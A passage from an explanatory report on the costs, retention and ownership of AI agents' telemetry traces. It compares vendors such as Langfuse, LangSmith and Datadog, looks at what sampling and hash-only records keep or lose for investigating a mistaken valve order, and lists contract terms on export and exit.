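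| Destination | What mainly determines the bill | Retention | Every run | One run in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own Amazon storage | Gigabytes | 180 days | $1,000 | $100 |
| Langfuse Pro | Traces and steps | 3 years | $7,900 | $1,050 |
| LangSmith Plus | Runs and users | 180 days | $22,600 | $2,400 |
| Datadog Pro | Model calls | 90 days | $45,100 | $4,600 |

The LangSmith prices and Datadog's rates for extra usage come from comparisons that Langfuse published to win customers from both. Pydantic, another competitor, also lists Datadog's rate as $3.50 per 10,000 extra model calls. A company of this size would probably negotiate a discount from any of the three vendors.

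The Amazon figure covers storing and maintaining the files. The platforms also provide search, dashboards and evaluation tools, which the company would otherwise have to build or install. If that work took half the time of an engineer who costs $12,000 a month, the first row would rise to $7,000, close to Langfuse's price.

The results depend on the length of a run and how many of its spans are model calls. If only five of the 40 spans were model calls, Datadog's bill would fall to about $11,400. In Langfuse's own example, which has ten steps per run, LangSmith costs about six times as much as Langfuse. At 40 steps it costs less than three times as much, and at roughly 120 the two would cost the same.

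Pydantic's comparison implies a rate of $2 per million extra records for its own service, Logfire. A month's 120 million spans would then cost about $270, less than 1% of Datadog's bill. A buyer would need to check how long Pydantic keeps records at that price and how large each may be.

### What sampling saves and destroys

Keeping only a random tenth of all runs, as in the last column of the table, would save the company $900 a month in its own storage but about $40,500 a month at Datadog. The company therefore has a much stronger incentive to discard evidence when a vendor with high usage prices owns the store.

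A random 10% sample still keeps 10,000 runs a day, plenty for estimating average cost or spotting a common error. But the trace of any particular valve order has a 90% chance of being gone. If an investigator needs the traces of two separate runs, for example because both used the same approval, the chance that both survive is 1%.

The company can instead decide which traces to keep after each run ends. Many teams keep those with errors, but the trace of the mistaken order for 4,000 valves contained no errors. It would be better to keep the trace of every run that spends money, sends something outside the company or asks for approval, and a sample of the rest.

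The software that makes this choice has to hold all the spans until the run ends. The purchasing run took almost 25 minutes, and the company's agents would produce about 3.5 GB of telemetry in that time. Holding that much is manageable, but software that decides after 30 seconds would decide long before the manager approved the order.

What a vendor charges for also affects which evidence customers cut. Pricing per step encourages them to drop tool calls, pricing per run encourages them to leave whole runs untraced, and pricing per gigabyte encourages them to cut text. Dynatrace's *Pricing you can trust* lists $0.20 per GiB for ingesting and processing logs, so this company's 6 TB a month would cost about $1,100 before storage. Datadog charges nothing for tool and workflow spans, so its customers save no money by dropping the span that records an approval.

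Usage limits can cause unplanned sampling. LangSmith rejects traces after a customer reaches its self-imposed monthly limit, and accepts at most 25,000 steps in a single trace. An agent stuck in a loop could use up the monthly limit, leaving the company without traces for its other agents.

### Storing hashes instead of full text

Smaller records can also save space, as sampling does. The audit records that Shah and Kathrotia designed contain mainly identifiers, labels and hashes, and average 524 bytes. With one such record for each of the 4 million daily spans, 180 days of records would take up 377 GB and cost about $10 a month to store on Amazon. In their tests, writing a record typically took 12.5 to 82 microseconds, depending on the step.

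A hash can't restore a text that everyone has deleted, so the company has to keep some full text. It could divide its storage as follows:

- Hashes and identifiers for every span, for 180 days: $10 a month.
- Full text of every run, for 30 days: $159 a month.
- Full text of the 5% of runs that place orders, for another 150 days: $40 a month.

This comes to about $210 a month, compared with $954 for keeping all the text for 180 days. The saving of roughly $750 a month is small for a company with 2,000 agents, so privacy is a better reason than cost to delete the rest.

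Some conversation text has to be kept longer because an agent may save a note from it, such as "this supplier sells valves singly", and rely on that note in a later run. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the conversation for as long as the agent keeps the note. Otherwise an investigator could see that the agent acted on the note but not where the note came from.

Telemetry takes up much more space for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because it has to include screenshots. A hash can't show what was on the screen, and the program may look different the next day. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that full screenshots of a thousand steps take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes, compared with about half a megabyte for the audit records.

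### How price and architecture choose the owner

A company may never decide who should own its traces. Suppose a developer at the manufacturer built an agent with LangChain's framework in July 2026 and chose LangSmith because one setting turns on tracing. LangSmith keeps ordinary traces for 14 days. By default, new automatic evaluators move the traces they score to the longer retention period, which costs more. The developer would have set up the evaluators to measure quality, but their settings would also determine which orders still had a record after two weeks.

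In August, LangChain limited bulk export to its Enterprise plan for new customers. Existing customers on the cheaper Plus plan can use it only until 1 February 2027. Self-hosting LangSmith also requires the Enterprise plan, according to LangChain's *Pricing*. The manufacturer could therefore lose its easiest way to retrieve its history without making any decision about ownership.

Langfuse separates storage from reading by plan. Customers on its Core plan can read only the last 90 days of traces, but Langfuse stores older ones and makes them readable if the customer upgrades. The manufacturer would have to pay for a higher plan to read its own approval record after 90 days. Automatic deletion after a chosen period is also available only on the higher plans, so a Core customer may have personal data in storage that it can no longer see.

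An ownership clause doesn't settle these points. According to the summary of Langfuse's *Terms and Conditions* (2025), customers own their data, but Langfuse may use it to deliver and improve its service.

There are conflicting accounts of whether LangChain may train models on its customers' data. Langfuse reports that from 1 December 2026 LangChain may train on the traces of self-serve customers who haven't opted out, and that opting out later stops only future use. On its pricing page, LangChain rules out training models on customers' data. A customer that objects to training should check which terms apply to its account and turn off the training setting if the account has one.

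The OpenTelemetry Collector can send the same spans to two destinations, so the company in the cost example could keep 180 days of spans in its own storage and use Datadog's standard 15-day retention for daily work. That would cost about $22,100 a month, compared with $45,100 for 90 days at Datadog alone.

### Contract terms that keep the choice open

Besides the clauses that fill gaps in the law, such as a right to stop scheduled deletion during a dispute, the manufacturer should ask any vendor that stores its traces for five commitments before the first agent goes live:

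- Export: the vendor copies complete traces to the manufacturer's own storage every day, in a documented format, and can't move this feature to a more expensive plan during the contract.
- Retention: the vendor keeps traces readable for a minimum period at a fixed price, and warns the manufacturer whenever it rejects or drops any.
- Notice of access: the vendor reports each time its staff open a trace, with the reason and an identifier that the manufacturer can match to a run.
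- Cooperation after incidents: the vendor names a contact and searches its records for the identifiers the manufacturer supplies within an agreed number of days.
- Data return on exit: the vendor returns the full history, including evaluation scores and staff comments, then deletes its copies and lists anything it will keep.

Existing services are a guide to what is realistic. Anthropic's reports of staff access may not cover data from before the customer enabled the service, so the manufacturer should enable it before the agent starts work. Langfuse gives 30 days' notice of new terms and refunds customers who leave because of them. LangChain deletes prompts and outputs after the retention period but may keep some metadata indefinitely.

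The exit clause should also specify who pays for the transfer. Moving 36 TB out of Amazon's cloud would cost about $3,200 at $0.09 per GB, the rate AWS uses in an example for its Irish region. AWS invites EU customers to ask for a lower rate where the Data Act applies.

If a small manufacturer can get only one of these terms, it should choose daily export. Its own copy will still be available if a dispute begins after the vendor's retention period ends, and it will lose at most a day of traces if the vendor closes.
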